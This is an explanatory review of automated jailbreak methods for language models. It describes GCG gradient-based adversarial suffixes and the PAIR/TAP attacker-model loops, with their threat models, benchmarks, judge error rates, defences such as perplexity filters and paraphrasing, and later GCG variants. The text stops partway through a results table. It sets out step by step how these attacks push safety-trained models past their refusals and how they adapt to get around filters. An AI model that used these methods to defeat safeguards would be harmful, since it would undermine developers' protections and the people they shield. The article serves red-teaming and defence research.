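# Gradient-based adversarial suffixes (GCG) and black-box LLM-generated jailbreaks: access, transfer and cost

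## What a jailbreak attack is and what the attacker can see

A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained language model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. People wrote the early ones by hand and collected them on websites, often as role-play scenes that had the model speak as a character without rules. In 2023 researchers automated the work in two ways. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an algorithm that uses a model's internal calculations to find a short string of text that gets the model to answer a request when added to the end of it. Later that year, *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey et al., 2023) introduced PAIR, in which one language model writes a prompt, reads the target model's reply, and revises the prompt.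 TAP is a later method of the same kind. Developers can test a model with either kind of attack, and researchers disagree about which test matters more.

### How a model answers and refuses

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply is the product of these steps:

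p(reply | prompt) = p(x₁ | prompt) × p(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × p(x₃ | prompt, x₁, x₂) × …

A model assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt, including replies it will in practice never give. Jailbreak algorithms depend on this. A model asked for something forbidden may put nearly all its probability on an apology and a tiny amount on "Sure, here is", and the attacker looks for wording that makes the second reply more likely.

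A gradient measures how much the result of a calculation would change if each input number changed slightly. Developers use gradients during training to adjust a model's weights, the numbers the model learns. An attacker who has the weights can keep them fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the prompt instead, to estimate which token swaps would make a chosen reply more likely.

In safety training, which follows the main training run, developers train the model further on examples of good answers and on people's comparisons between answers, so that it declines certain requests. It usually declines with some form of "I'm sorry, but I can't do that", which Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) call a refusal message in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), describes attacks on this stage as attempts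 to recover or re-enable capabilities that the developer meant to curb. This description fits jailbreaks fairly well, since the attacker only gets the model to produce what it could already produce.

In a jailbreak the attacker is the user, whereas in prompt injection, a related problem, the attacker hides hostile instructions in a web page or document that the model reads while doing a task for someone else.

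### What the attacker can see

A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want, what they can see and do, and what resources they have. GCG and PAIR differ most in what the attacker can see.

Black-box access is the least an attacker can have. The attacker sends text to the model and reads the text it returns, through a chat window or a programming interface that works the same way. They can score each reply and resend a prompt to see how often it works. But they can't measure how close a failed prompt came to working, because refusals read much the same whether the prompt almost worked or was hopeless. The attacker therefore has to decide what to try next from the wording of the replies or from a second model's rating of them.

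Some interfaces also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its tokens. Suppose two prompts both draw an apology, but "Sure" had a one in ten thousand chance of opening the reply under the first and a one in fifty chance under the second. An attacker with log-probabilities can see that the second prompt made "Sure" two hundred times more likely, even though both replies look the same, and can keep refining that prompt. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that someone with log-probabilities may also be able to work out details of a model's architecture, such as the size of its internal layers, though their paper is about outside evaluators, not attackers.

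A fine-tuning interface lets a customer upload training examples and use a version of the model trained on them. The customer can change the weights this way without seeing them. An attacker can therefore alter the model instead of the prompt, and NIST calls attacks that remove refusals this way "fine-tuning circumvention". Fine-tuning access does not simply rank above access to log-probabilities, since a company can offer either without the other. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which discusses access for auditors, classes both as intermediate access, between text and weights. It claims a strict order only where the stronger access lets its holder compute the weaker. For example, someone with the weights can compute log-probabilities, which in turn give more information than text.

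White-box access means the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients through it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access. They can find the exact probability of any reply to any prompt, compute which token swaps look promising, and run the search on their own machines, where the developer can't see it or slow it down. They can also retrain the model however they like.

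Definitions of white-box and grey-box access vary. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) counts fine-tuning as part of white-box access. Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box and only fine-tuning with a custom training objective as white-box. NIST's general definition of a white-box attack requires full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and NIST lists an attacker who has the parameters but not the training data as a grey-box case. Read strictly, that would make most attacks on downloadable models grey-box. Jain and colleagues use "gray-box" for an attacker who has neither the model's parameters nor the filters around it. Jailbreak papers mostly use "white-box" to mean access to weights and gradients, which is the useful sense here.

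### What the attack looks like

What an attacker can see is a separate question from what the attack looks like. GCG, a white-box attack, needs the model's gradients and produces an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that is often unreadable. PAIR, a black-box attack, needs only the model's replies and produces an LLM-generated jailbreak, a readable prompt that an attacker language model writes and revises. These two examples do not show that access determines readability in general.

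An attack can choose individual tokens without using the model's gradients. The PAIR paper mentions a 2023 method by Maus and colleagues that does this with only black-box access. It searches a continuous space by Bayesian optimisation (a way of using the results of a limited number of trials to choose what to try next), converts each point it tries into tokens, and queries the model with them. Strings built token by token in this way are often as unreadable as GCG's.

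The remaining combination, white-box access and readable text, has a less impressive example. Jain and colleagues took GCG and added a second goal, low perplexity. Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds a piece of text, so fluent sentences score low and gibberish scores high. A weight α set the balance between the two goals:

loss = (1 − α) × (loss on the wanted reply) + α × (loss on fluency)

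At α = 0.1, the suffixes almost always passed a filter that checked the perplexity of the whole prompt, but only about a fifth passed one that checked it ten tokens at a time. With more weight on fluency, the attack did worse than sending the harmful request with no suffix at all. Cutting the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 raised average success from 32% to 52%, and about a third of the attacks passed the stricter filter. Low perplexity does not guarantee good prose, so this white-box search moves towards readable text without fully producing it. Jain and colleagues attributed the weak results to the search methods available at the time, and left open whether better methods would succeed.

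A filter that catches gibberish won't catch a readable attack, however the attacker found it. Keeping a model's weights secret prevents attackers from computing gradients through that model, but they can still paste in gibberish they found elsewhere.

### Attacks that travel, and attacks that adapt

An attacker optimises an attack on a source model and then uses it against a target model. The attack transfers if it works on a model or a request it wasn't optimised for. An attacker who wants to break a closed model can download an open one, called a surrogate model, and attack that instead. Zou and colleagues did this with Vicuna and Guanaco, two open chat models, and then tried the suffixes on commercial systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

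A universal suffix is one suffix optimised to work on many different requests. In one experiment, Zou and colleagues optimised a single suffix over 25 harmful requests and then tried it on 100 others. Universal suffixes appeal to attackers because the compute-intensive search only has to be done once, and anybody can then copy the result.

An adaptive attack is one redesigned with knowledge of the defence it faces, such as GCG with an added fluency goal to get past a perplexity filter. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, insist on testing new defences against adaptive attacks, because attacks carried over from an undefended model give only a lower bound on how often the defence can fail. Even if a defence blocks all the old suffixes, an attacker who knows about it may still get through.

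### The test sets

Papers measure an attack by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests for which it obtains a harmful answer. A judge, which may be a rule, a classifier, a language model or a person, decides whether an answer is harmful. The ASR depends on the test requests and the judge as well as on the attack, and neither the requests nor the judge is standard across papers.

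AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues built for the GCG paper, is one of three lists often used to test jailbreaks. It has 500 harmful strings, which the model must reproduce exactly, and 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions, where any reasonable attempt to comply counts as a success. Many of the behaviours are near copies of each other, so the PAIR paper used a subset of 50.

JailbreakBench is smaller, with 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories drawn from OpenAI's usage policies. Of these, 55 are new and the rest come from earlier sets. It pairs each behaviour with a harmless request on the same topic, so that a model cannot score well by refusing everything. Its leaderboard labels each attack by access, listing GCG as white-box, PAIR as black-box, and a random search over suffixes as "logprob access".

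HarmBench (Mazeika et al., 2024) covers a broader range of harms, including copyright infringement, and some of its requests involve images. It also has its own judge, a version of Meta's Llama 2 13B fine-tuned to classify whether a reply is an instance of a stated harmful behaviour.

### Why the judge matters

The simplest judge, which the GCG paper made popular, checks a reply against a list of refusal phrases and counts it as a jailbreak if none of them appears. It takes little compute and anyone can reproduce it, but it produces both false positives and false negatives. A reply that rambles, misunderstands the request or offers something useless counts as a success if it contains none of the phrases. The list also includes words such as "illegal" and "unethical", so a reply that complies in full but adds a warning can count as a refusal.

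The PAIR paper tested this rule and five other judges. The team collected 100 prompts and replies on AdvBench behaviours, about half of them real jailbreaks, and had three expert annotators label each one. The annotators agreed about 95% of the time, and the team used their majority vote as the correct label.

| Judge | Agreement with human majority | Non-jailbreaks marked as jailbreaks | Jailbreaks missed |
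|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% |
| Classifier from a 2023 red-teaming competition | 81% | 11% | 30% |
| GCG's refusal-phrase rule | 80% | 23% | 16% |
| Llama Guard (Meta's safety classifier) | 76% | 7% | 47% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned BERT (a small, older language model) | 66% | 4% | 74% |

GPT-4's judgments were closest to the annotators'. Chao and colleagues nevertheless used Llama Guard for their main PAIR experiments because other researchers can run it and because they considered it worse to call a harmless reply a jailbreak than to miss a real one. With only about 50 replies on each side, a single reply changes these error rates by around two percentage points, so the large gaps are much more meaningful than the small ones.

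If an attack succeeds on a share s of requests, a judge with false positive rate f and miss rate m will report a success rate of s(1 − m) + (1 − s)f. With the error rates in the table, an attack that works 10% of the time would score about 29% under the refusal-phrase rule and about 12% under Llama Guard. An attack that works 80% of the time would score about 72% and 44%, and one that never works would still score 23% under the phrase rule. These error rates will not carry over exactly to other attacks and models, but a difference between the ASRs in two papers may come from the judges rather than the attacks.

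These error rates do change from one collection of replies to the next. In JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues repeated the exercise with 300 examples, including 100 harmless requests chosen to resemble harmful ones. The phrase rule's false positive rate rose to 64.2%, presumably because a model does not usually apologise when it properly answers a harmless question. Llama Guard's miss rate rose from 47% to 60.9%. But in *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of attacks spread over several turns, a Llama Guard judge made the opposite error, marking many harmless answers as unsafe.

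Better judges now exist. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on the same human-labelled replies. The best was JADES, which breaks the harmful request into sub-questions and scores the reply on each. It matched the human labels 92.3% of the time on one dataset and 95.2% on another. JailbreakBench's judging method, which asks a language model for a single overall verdict, did much worse on the dataset that left out plain refusals, where about a third of the replies it called jailbreaks were not jailbreaks according to the human labels. These results call for some caution because the team behind JADES also built one of the two datasets, and Mu ran JailbreakBench's method on a different underlying model from the original.

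Researchers define a successful jailbreak differently. Zou and colleagues count a reasonable attempt at the task. In the PAIR paper, a GPT-4 judge scores responses from 1 to 10, and only a 10, which requires a full and detailed answer, counts as a success. Human labeling doesn't remove the problem, because labelers still have to decide whether a partial answer is a jailbreak.

### The dispute

A developer with a limited budget for testing a model before release has to decide which attacker the tests should imitate. In its definitions, NIST gives reasons for testing against both white-box and black-box attackers. It justifies white-box attacks as a test against "worst-case adversaries", and it calls black-box attacks "the most practical" because the attacker needs only the interface that everyone else uses.

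Those who favour gradient-based suffixes want to know how badly a model can fail when the attacker has as much information as possible, and they point out that a suffix found on an open model may work on a closed one. Those who favour query-only attacks answer that most people who attack a closed model will never have its weights. Jain and colleagues partly agree. They call white-box robustness "only an aspirational goal" and add that an attacker who has the weights could fine-tune the refusals away instead of jailbreaking the model. A third view is that developers should test against whatever attack a competent person would design after studying the defences in place, rather than argue about access.

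## The case for testing models with gradient-based suffixes

A chat model may refuse a harmful request however a person words it, yet answer when the right string of odd tokens follows it. Researchers who favour gradient-based tests think developers should look for such strings as directly as they can, by computing them from the model's weights. Zou and colleagues make this case in the GCG paper. They observe that developers mostly train models to withstand tricky prompts written by hand, and they suspect that much of this training will prove insufficient because automated attacks are faster and more effective.

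Automated attacks on text had been hard to build because text can only be changed by swapping whole tokens, whereas an attacker can change every pixel of an image by a tiny amount, following the gradient towards a wrong answer. A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 10⁹⁰ possible forms. Earlier in 2023, Carlini and others had reported that automatic search did not reliably break safety-trained chat models, even with access to the weights.

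### How GCG chooses a suffix

The attacker begins with a request, a meaningless starting suffix such as a row of exclamation marks, and a target string, which is the opening of the reply the attacker wants. For the request "Write a tutorial on [forbidden task]", the target would be "Sure, here is a tutorial on [forbidden task]". The attacker relies on the model to continue once it has begun to comply.

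Zou and colleagues considered longer and shorter targets. A complete harmful answer makes a poor target because a request has many good answers, and the attacker might pick one that the model was unlikely to give. It would also tie the suffix to a single request. A bare "Sure" is too easy to get, since a suffix that amounted to "never mind, tell me a joke" would produce it but nothing harmful. Repeating the request in the target makes changing the subject much less useful.

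GCG then gives each suffix a score, called the loss:

L = −log p(target string | request + suffix)

The attacker wants L to be as low as possible. L is about 6.9 when the model gives the target string a probability of 1 in 1,000, and about 0.7 when the probability is 1 in 2.

To look for tokens that lower the loss, GCG represents each position in the suffix as a one-hot vector, a list of 32,000 numbers with a 1 for the current token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. The gradient of the loss with respect to these numbers estimates how the loss would change if any given token replaced the current one. A single gradient computation gives the estimates for all 20 positions.

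The estimates are rough, because a gradient describes tiny changes and a token swap is a large one. GCG therefore uses them only to make a shortlist, and repeats these steps:

1. For each position, keep the k tokens whose estimates promise the largest fall in the loss.
2. Build a batch of candidate suffixes. Each one differs from the current suffix by a single token, with the position and the shortlisted replacement picked at random.
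3. Run the model on every candidate and compute its exact loss.
4. Adopt the candidate with the lowest loss, and start again from there.

In the main experiments, k was 256, the batch had 512 candidates, and the search ran for 500 steps. With 20 positions and 32,000 tokens, there are about 640,000 possible swaps at each step. The gradient narrows these to 20 × 256 = 5,120, and the batch tests about a tenth of those. Over 500 steps, this takes 256,000 model evaluations, whereas testing every swap would take 320 million. Jain and colleagues put the budget of a GCG attack on two models at 513,000 evaluations, which matches 512 candidates and one gradient computation per step for each model.

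Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) had already used a closely related procedure in *AutoPrompt* to find out what language models know. In one experiment, they searched for words to place after a sentence from a film review so that a model would fill in a blank with a word showing whether the review was favourable. The best template for the model RoBERTa added "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", which a person would be unlikely to try. It classified 91% of the test sentences correctly, compared with 85% for a sensible template written by hand.

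Like GCG, AutoPrompt uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens and then tests candidates by computing the actual loss. But AutoPrompt tests replacements at only one preselected position per step, while GCG considers all positions. If the preselected position has no good replacement, AutoPrompt makes no progress in that step, while GCG can still swap a token elsewhere. Zou and colleagues call this change seemingly minor but found that it had a surprisingly large effect.

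A small extension to GCG produces universal suffixes. The attacker gives each of several requests its own target string and adds up the losses. GCG scales down large gradients before adding them so that no single request dominates the shortlist. It starts with one request and adds the next only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones, because this gave better results than optimising for all of them from the beginning. The attacker can also add up losses from several models, most easily if the models share a vocabulary. Zou and colleagues did this for the suffixes they tried on commercial systems.

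### Results on open models

Zou and colleagues attacked Vicuna-7B, which was trained on ChatGPT conversations, and Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model from Meta. They compared GCG with AutoPrompt and with GBDA and PEZ, which treat the choice of tokens as a continuous optimization problem and convert the solution back into text. The table gives success rates on AdvBench. Each method made a separate attack for each of 100 strings or behaviours for the "individual" columns, and one suffix from 25 behaviours for the "universal" columns.

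| Model | Method | Individual strings | Individual behaviours | Universal, 25 used in search | Universal, 100 new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GBDA | 0% | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| | PEZ | 0% | 11% | 4% | 3% |
| | AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| | GCG | 88% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GBDA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | PEZ | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| | AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% | 36% | 35% |
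| | GCG | 57% | 56% | 88% | 84% |

The two continuous methods hardly worked. Zou and colleagues remark that an attacker who could feed a model arbitrary points in its internal token space would break it easily, but those points usually match no actual text, and a chat window accepts only text.

Vicuna is so easy to attack that its results on behaviours don't separate GCG from AutoPrompt. On Llama-2, GCG leads by 11 percentage points on 100 individual behaviours, though some of that gap could be luck. Its lead is much clearer when the model must produce an exact string, and when one universal suffix has to work for every request. The universal figures are less certain, though, because each comes from a single suffix, and another run might have found a better or worse one.

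On Llama-2, a single suffix for all requests surprisingly did better than a separate suffix for each one. The universal search may have done better because it used more computation. Both searches ran for 500 steps, but the universal search tested its candidates on up to 25 requests at a time, which provided far more evidence for choosing among them.

### Why a search makes a good test

Hand-written jailbreaks depend on someone having the right idea. GCG needs a list of requests, the model's weights and computing time, so any developer can run it on a new model without hiring people who are good at tricking chatbots. It also finds inputs that people would be unlikely to try, though some are partly readable. One suffix contained a garbled instruction to restate the first sentence starting with "Sure", which is close to what the attackers wanted, even though the search started from arbitrary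 text and the loss did not reward readable words.

Refusals also give researchers an unusually clear standard of failure. Zou and colleagues point out that no added text should make a model give out harmful instructions, so any string that does counts as a failure. In earlier work on classifiers, text added to a film review might change the review's meaning as well as the classifier's label, so researchers had to restrict attackers to changes such as synonyms.

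An attack's success rate is a lower bound on a model's weakness. If GCG finds a working suffix for 56 requests out of 100, then working suffixes exist for at least those 56, and GCG may have missed suffixes for the other 44. Shin and colleagues used the same logic when they described prompting as giving a "lower bound" on the knowledge a model contains.

Later attacks on the same model show that the bound can be far below the true value. In *TAO-Attack*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured success rates on Llama-2-7B-Chat of 54% for GCG and 100% for I-GCG, a 2025 successor with an improved search. PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests and TAP on 4%. The methods did not all receive equal computation, so these figures do not show which attack is most efficient. But a developer who had tested Llama-2 only with PAIR or TAP could have concluded that it was fairly safe, even though I-GCG could get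 a harmful answer to every request in the test.

Jain and colleagues point out that an attacker with the weights could fine-tune the refusals away, which makes GCG less realistic as an attack. But GCG can still measure how many ways around a model's refusals remain, even if nobody would attack the model this way.

GCG's success rate is a lower bound on a model's vulnerability only if the judge doesn't count failed attacks as successes. The refusal-phrase rule can inflate the rate. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran GCG on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small chat model from Alibaba. It succeeded on 93.3% of AdvBench requests by the refusal-phrase rule, but on only 62.6% with GPT-4o as the judge. On Llama-3.2-1B, the rates were 68.7% and 39.9%.

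### Filters and the attacks that adapt to them

The most common objection to testing with unreadable suffixes is that a simple filter can stop them. Jain and colleagues built theirs from perplexity. For a prompt of n tokens, the filter computes

log perplexity = −(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

and blocks the prompt if the result is above a threshold. They set the threshold at the highest value for any plain AdvBench request, so the filter lets all of those through. A second version measured the text ten tokens at a time and blocked the prompt if any stretch scored too high, which prevents a long fluent request from hiding a short burst of gibberish.

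Both versions of the filter were tested on five open chat models, using suffixes that GCG had found without a fluency constraint. The version that measured whole prompts caught every attack on four of the models and 99% of attacks on the fifth. The windowed version caught every attack on all five.

The filters also blocked harmless prompts. On a set of ordinary instructions, the whole-prompt filter blocked about 6% on average and the windowed filter about 9%. The highest rate was 16%, on a model called Guanaco. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, a filter that stops every attack and 9% of everything else will block about 90 harmless prompts for each attack. Jain and colleagues call a loss of one harmless request in ten "untenable" and suggest that developers send flagged prompts to other defences or use the flags to spot malicious users.

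Supporters of gradient-based testing reply that an attacker who knows about a filter can optimise against it. Their evidence for this was weak in 2023, when Jain and colleagues tried to add fluency to GCG's loss and mostly failed. The result surprised Jain and colleagues because attacks on image models usually meet such combined goals easily.

Adapting the attack worked better against paraphrasing. ChatGPT rewrote each prompt before it reached the target model, which usually removed the suffix. On Vicuna, GCG's success rate fell from 79% to 5%, the same as with no attack. On Guanaco it fell from 96% to 33%, close to the 31% for plain requests. But paraphrasing also lowered the models' answer-quality scores on harmless instructions by about 10% to 15%. To get around this defence, an attacker can find a suffix that breaks the target model, then search for a second string that makes the paraphraser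 output that suffix word for word. Jain and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-Chat as the paraphraser and got it to return all ten tokens of a suffix. This required access to the paraphraser's weights, and they reported a single demonstration rather than a success rate.

More recent attacks adapt GCG to other defences, though the results don't show that every filter fails. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) changes GCG's loss to attack a defence that looks for signs of a jailbreak in the model's internal representations. *SlotGCG* (Jeong, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) scatters the adversarial tokens through the prompt and reports a 42% higher success rate than earlier methods against defences that filter the input.

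The case for testing with gradient-based suffixes also depends on whether the developer is testing a model or a whole service. A company that runs a closed model can put a perplexity filter in front of it. With an open-weight model, the user decides whether to install the filter, so the developer can rely only on the model's own training to prevent harmful answers.

Jain and colleagues instead conclude from GCG that attackers should be defined by how much computation they can use. Attacks on language models take five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image models, so a defence that multiplies that amount again may be worth having even if it can be broken in principle. The computation required also limits how a developer can respond to a failed test. The best-established remedy for image models is to generate fresh attacks throughout training and teach the model to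 resist them. Jain and colleagues considered this infeasible for language models because a single GCG suffix can take hours to generate on several processors. They tried training on hand-written attacks instead, and GCG's success rate changed by less than one percentage point.

### What GCG's successors change

If a test gives only a lower bound, a better search improves the test. Researchers have produced many variants of GCG since 2023. These variants mostly change the loss, the starting suffix, how the search picks tokens, or where the tokens go in the prompt.

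A weakness in the original loss is that it covers only the opening of the reply. A model may write "Sure, here is a tutorial", as the target string demands, and then add that it cannot help. It may also go on to write something harmless under a harmful title. TAO-Attack deals with these failures in turn. Xu and colleagues first collect refusals from the target model, and then optimise

L₁ = −log p(target | request + suffix) + α × log p(refusal | request + suffix + target)

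The added term falls as the refusal becomes less likely, so the search looks for suffixes that make the model begin with the target string and not refuse afterwards. Once the reply begins with that string, the attack switches to a second loss, which replaces the stored refusal with whatever the model has just written after the target. This pushes the search away from that continuation. If refusals reappear for several steps in a row, the attack returns to the first loss.

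The researchers also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. With GCG's token selection and a target string in the style of I-GCG, the attack succeeded on 55% of requests. Improved token selection raised this to 65%, and adding the loss that penalises refusals raised it to 100%. The final version took 261 steps on average, compared with 702 for the first. The new loss looks much more important than the new token selection, but the researchers dropped I-GCG's target string when they added the loss, so the effects of those two changes are hard to separate. All of the success rates are multiples of five, which suggests a small set of requests.

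Other work has changed what the loss measures. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) uses the model's internal activations to guide the suffix, on the premise that a refusal is detectable in the activations before it appears in the text.

The success of a GCG search depends heavily on where it starts. In *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024) tracked the loss for each token of the target string during a GCG run and found that the difficulty lay mainly in the first token. Their method, DeGCG, first searches for a suffix that makes the model open with a word such as "Sure", whatever the request, and then continues from that suffix with the full target string. Zou and colleagues had rejected "Sure" alone as a target because the model could produce it and then change the subject. This is less of a problem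 in DeGCG because the second stage restores the request to the target. On Llama-2 and the HarmBench requests, with the same total of 500 steps, success rose from 21.7% with GCG to 43.9% with DeGCG on the requests used in the search, and from 19.5% to 39.0% on new ones.

I-GCG first finds a suffix for an easy request, then starts every harder search from that suffix. With this starting point, both I-GCG and TAO-Attack reached 100% success on Llama-2. When Xu and colleagues gave both methods the same fixed starting suffix and up to 1,000 steps per request, I-GCG fell to 68% and TAO-Attack to 92%. So a good part of I-GCG's perfect score came from starting with the suffix from the easy request.

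Several variants keep GCG's loss and change how the search moves. The improved token selection in TAO-Attack rests on a point of geometry. A model represents each token as an embedding, a list of numbers that fixes a point in space, and GCG in effect scores a replacement v for the current token i by

score = −gradient · (eᵥ − eᵢ)

where eᵥ and eᵢ are the two embeddings. This product is large when v lies in the direction that lowers the loss, but it can also be large because v is simply far away. The gradient is a poor guide over long distances. Xu and colleagues therefore keep the tokens that lie in the best direction, and only then favour those that would move the suffix further.

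A greedy search can also get stuck at a suffix that no single swap improves. Tan and colleagues borrowed simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse option to reach a better one later. Their version, T-GCG, picks tokens and suffixes at random but favors better ones. On Llama-3.2-1B, it raised the success rate from 68.7% to 73.6% by the refusal-phrase rule, but the rate judged by GPT-4o stayed about the same, so there is little evidence that it obtained more harmful answers. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) keeps the ordinary GCG step but divides the computation among many short searches, then selects from their final suffixes and continues from those.

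*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces GCG's gradient computation with a learned prediction, made from a run of the model that the attack needs anyway. At GCG's usual settings this can save only a small part of the total compute, because each step computes one gradient and evaluates 512 candidates. It would help more in a search that tested far fewer candidates.

### Whether the tokens belong at the end

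GCG conventionally puts its tokens after the request, but work from 2026 gives reasons to question this. Jeong and colleagues took 50 AdvBench requests and inserted five adversarial tokens at every possible slot, from before the first token to after the last. They ran 100 steps of GCG against Llama-2-7B-Chat for each slot and recorded which slot gave the lowest loss. The end of the prompt was never the best slot. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a 15-token request has 16 slots. If all of them were equally good, the end would be best for only about three requests in 50, and about one in 25 such experiments would never find it best. The test does show that the best slot varies from one request to another.

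Searching every slot would take too much computation, so SlotGCG estimates which are promising. It puts a probe token in every slot and measures how much attention each probe receives just before the model starts to reply. Attention is the weight the model gives to earlier tokens when it processes later ones. SlotGCG then places more adversarial tokens in the slots that draw more attention and runs GCG as usual. The preparation takes about 200 milliseconds, and Jeong and colleagues report that adding SlotGCG to existing GCG-style attacks raises their success rates by 14% on average.

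*Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) compared adversarial tokens placed before the request with tokens placed after it, on five open chat models and 100 requests. Neither position was consistently better. Prefixes succeeded more often on Qwen2.5-7B (60% against 45%), and suffixes on Mistral-7B (94% against 71%). On Vicuna, prefixes succeeded on 83% of requests in their original position, and on 99% when the researchers also tried the same tokens at the end. A second attempt should bring some improvement, but moving the tokens takes almost no effort, and a test that tries only one position will miss these cases.

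The two studies' findings on attention conflict. SlotGCG reports that slots that draw more attention are more vulnerable. Eddoubi and colleagues found that during successful prefix attacks, the model attended mostly to the request in most of its layers, and much less to the adversarial tokens. Attention may still help in choosing slots, even if it doesn't explain why an attack succeeds.

### Larger and newer models

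Most of the results above come from chat models of about 7 billion parameters released in 2023 and 2024. Tan and colleagues attacked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that reasons before it answers. GCG obtained harmful answers to only 4.0% of the AdvBench requests, as judged by GPT-4o, and to 12.3% of a set of harmful programming requests. Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models are harder to attack because their loss is harder to optimise.

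Their experiment can't separate the effect of model size from other causes, because the three models came from three developers with different safety training, and only the largest reasons at length before it replies. The search was also small. It ran for 200 steps with batches of 100, or 20,000 evaluations, compared with 256,000 for Zou and colleagues. On Llama-2, a better search raised the success rate from about 55% to 100%, so the 4.0% could rise substantially with a larger budget or a newer attack.

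## The case for testing models with query-only attacks

The companies that run most commercial chatbots keep the weights secret, so an outsider can't run GCG directly on those models. Some researchers think developers should test against an attacker who sees only the replies, partly because most real attackers are in that position and partly because the successful prompts are readable, so developers can learn from them.

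### Whether attackers need gradients

A red team at Microsoft attacks the company's own AI products to find their weaknesses. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, report that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based methods, and sometimes better. In one operation, the team tested a model that reads both text and images. It usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but it often complied when the testers laid the instructions over an image. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that a commercial product surrounds its model with other software, and that the most effective attacks often combine weaknesses in several parts of the product.

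They sum up the lesson as "real attackers don't compute gradients, they prompt engineer", and credit the observation to *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022). That paper appeared before GCG and mostly concerns older kinds of machine learning, such as spam and phishing-page detectors. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident in which an attacker had computed gradients. They also examined phishing pages that had confused a security company's detector, and found that the attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping or stretching a logo.

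This evidence is suggestive, but neither paper measures how often real attackers use gradients against chat models. Microsoft's team describes its experience but gives no success rates for either kind of attack. The phishing pages came from about 9,000 that the detector was unsure about, so the sample would have missed any page that fooled it completely. When Apruzzese and colleagues presented the paper, they answered "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

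Skilled people also created many of Microsoft's simple attacks. These attacks show that an attacker can succeed without gradients, but a developer who wants to test every new model needs a more repeatable method than relying on skilled testers.

### How PAIR works

Chao and colleagues designed PAIR to write the kind of prompt that a person would write, without needing the person. For a request such as "Write a tutorial on [forbidden task]", PAIR repeats these steps:

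1. The attacker model reads its instructions and the request, and writes a prompt.
2. The target model replies to the prompt.
3. The judge reads the prompt and the reply, and gives a score of 1 for a jailbreak or 0 for anything else.
4. If the score is 0, PAIR adds the prompt, the reply and the score to the attacker's conversation history, and the attacker tries again.

PAIR keeps rewriting a single opening message until one version works or it runs out of queries. The attacker has the whole history of attempts, but the target receives each prompt as the start of a new conversation, so the attack doesn't build up over a long exchange.

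The attacker writes a short assessment with each new prompt, saying how the latest attempt compares with earlier ones and what to improve. Language models often do better when they write out their reasoning, and the assessments also let a researcher follow the search.

Chao and colleagues wrote three versions of the attacker's instructions, based on role-play, logical argument and appeals to authority. Each version includes examples of possible prompts and explains why they might work. In a test on Vicuna, removing the examples lowered PAIR's success rate from 93% to 76% and made the prompts more direct and less creative. Removing the written assessments lowered the rate only to 87%. This is weak evidence that the assessments help, because the paper's main results report 88% for the same attacker and target with nothing removed.

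PAIR runs many of these conversations, called streams, in parallel. The main experiments used 30 streams of at most three prompts each, so the target received at most 90 prompts per request. Chao and colleagues preferred many short streams because jailbreaks were most likely on the first or second prompt. In streams of more than 50 prompts, the attacker could get stuck in a loop.

Breadth helps even when each stream is unlikely to succeed. If every stream had a 5% chance and the streams were independent, the chance that at least one of the 30 succeeded would be

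1 − (1 − 0.05)³⁰ ≈ 79%

Real streams are not fully independent, since they share an attacker and a small set of instructions, so the true benefit is smaller.

### What PAIR achieved on seven models

Chao and colleagues ran PAIR on all 100 JailbreakBench behaviours, with the open model Mixtral 8x7B as the attacker and Llama Guard as the judge. For comparison, they ran GCG on the two targets whose weights they had, and tried ten popular hand-written jailbreak templates on every target, averaging the results over the ten.

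| Target | PAIR | GCG | Hand-written templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 56% | 56% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4% | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51% | needs weights | 20% |
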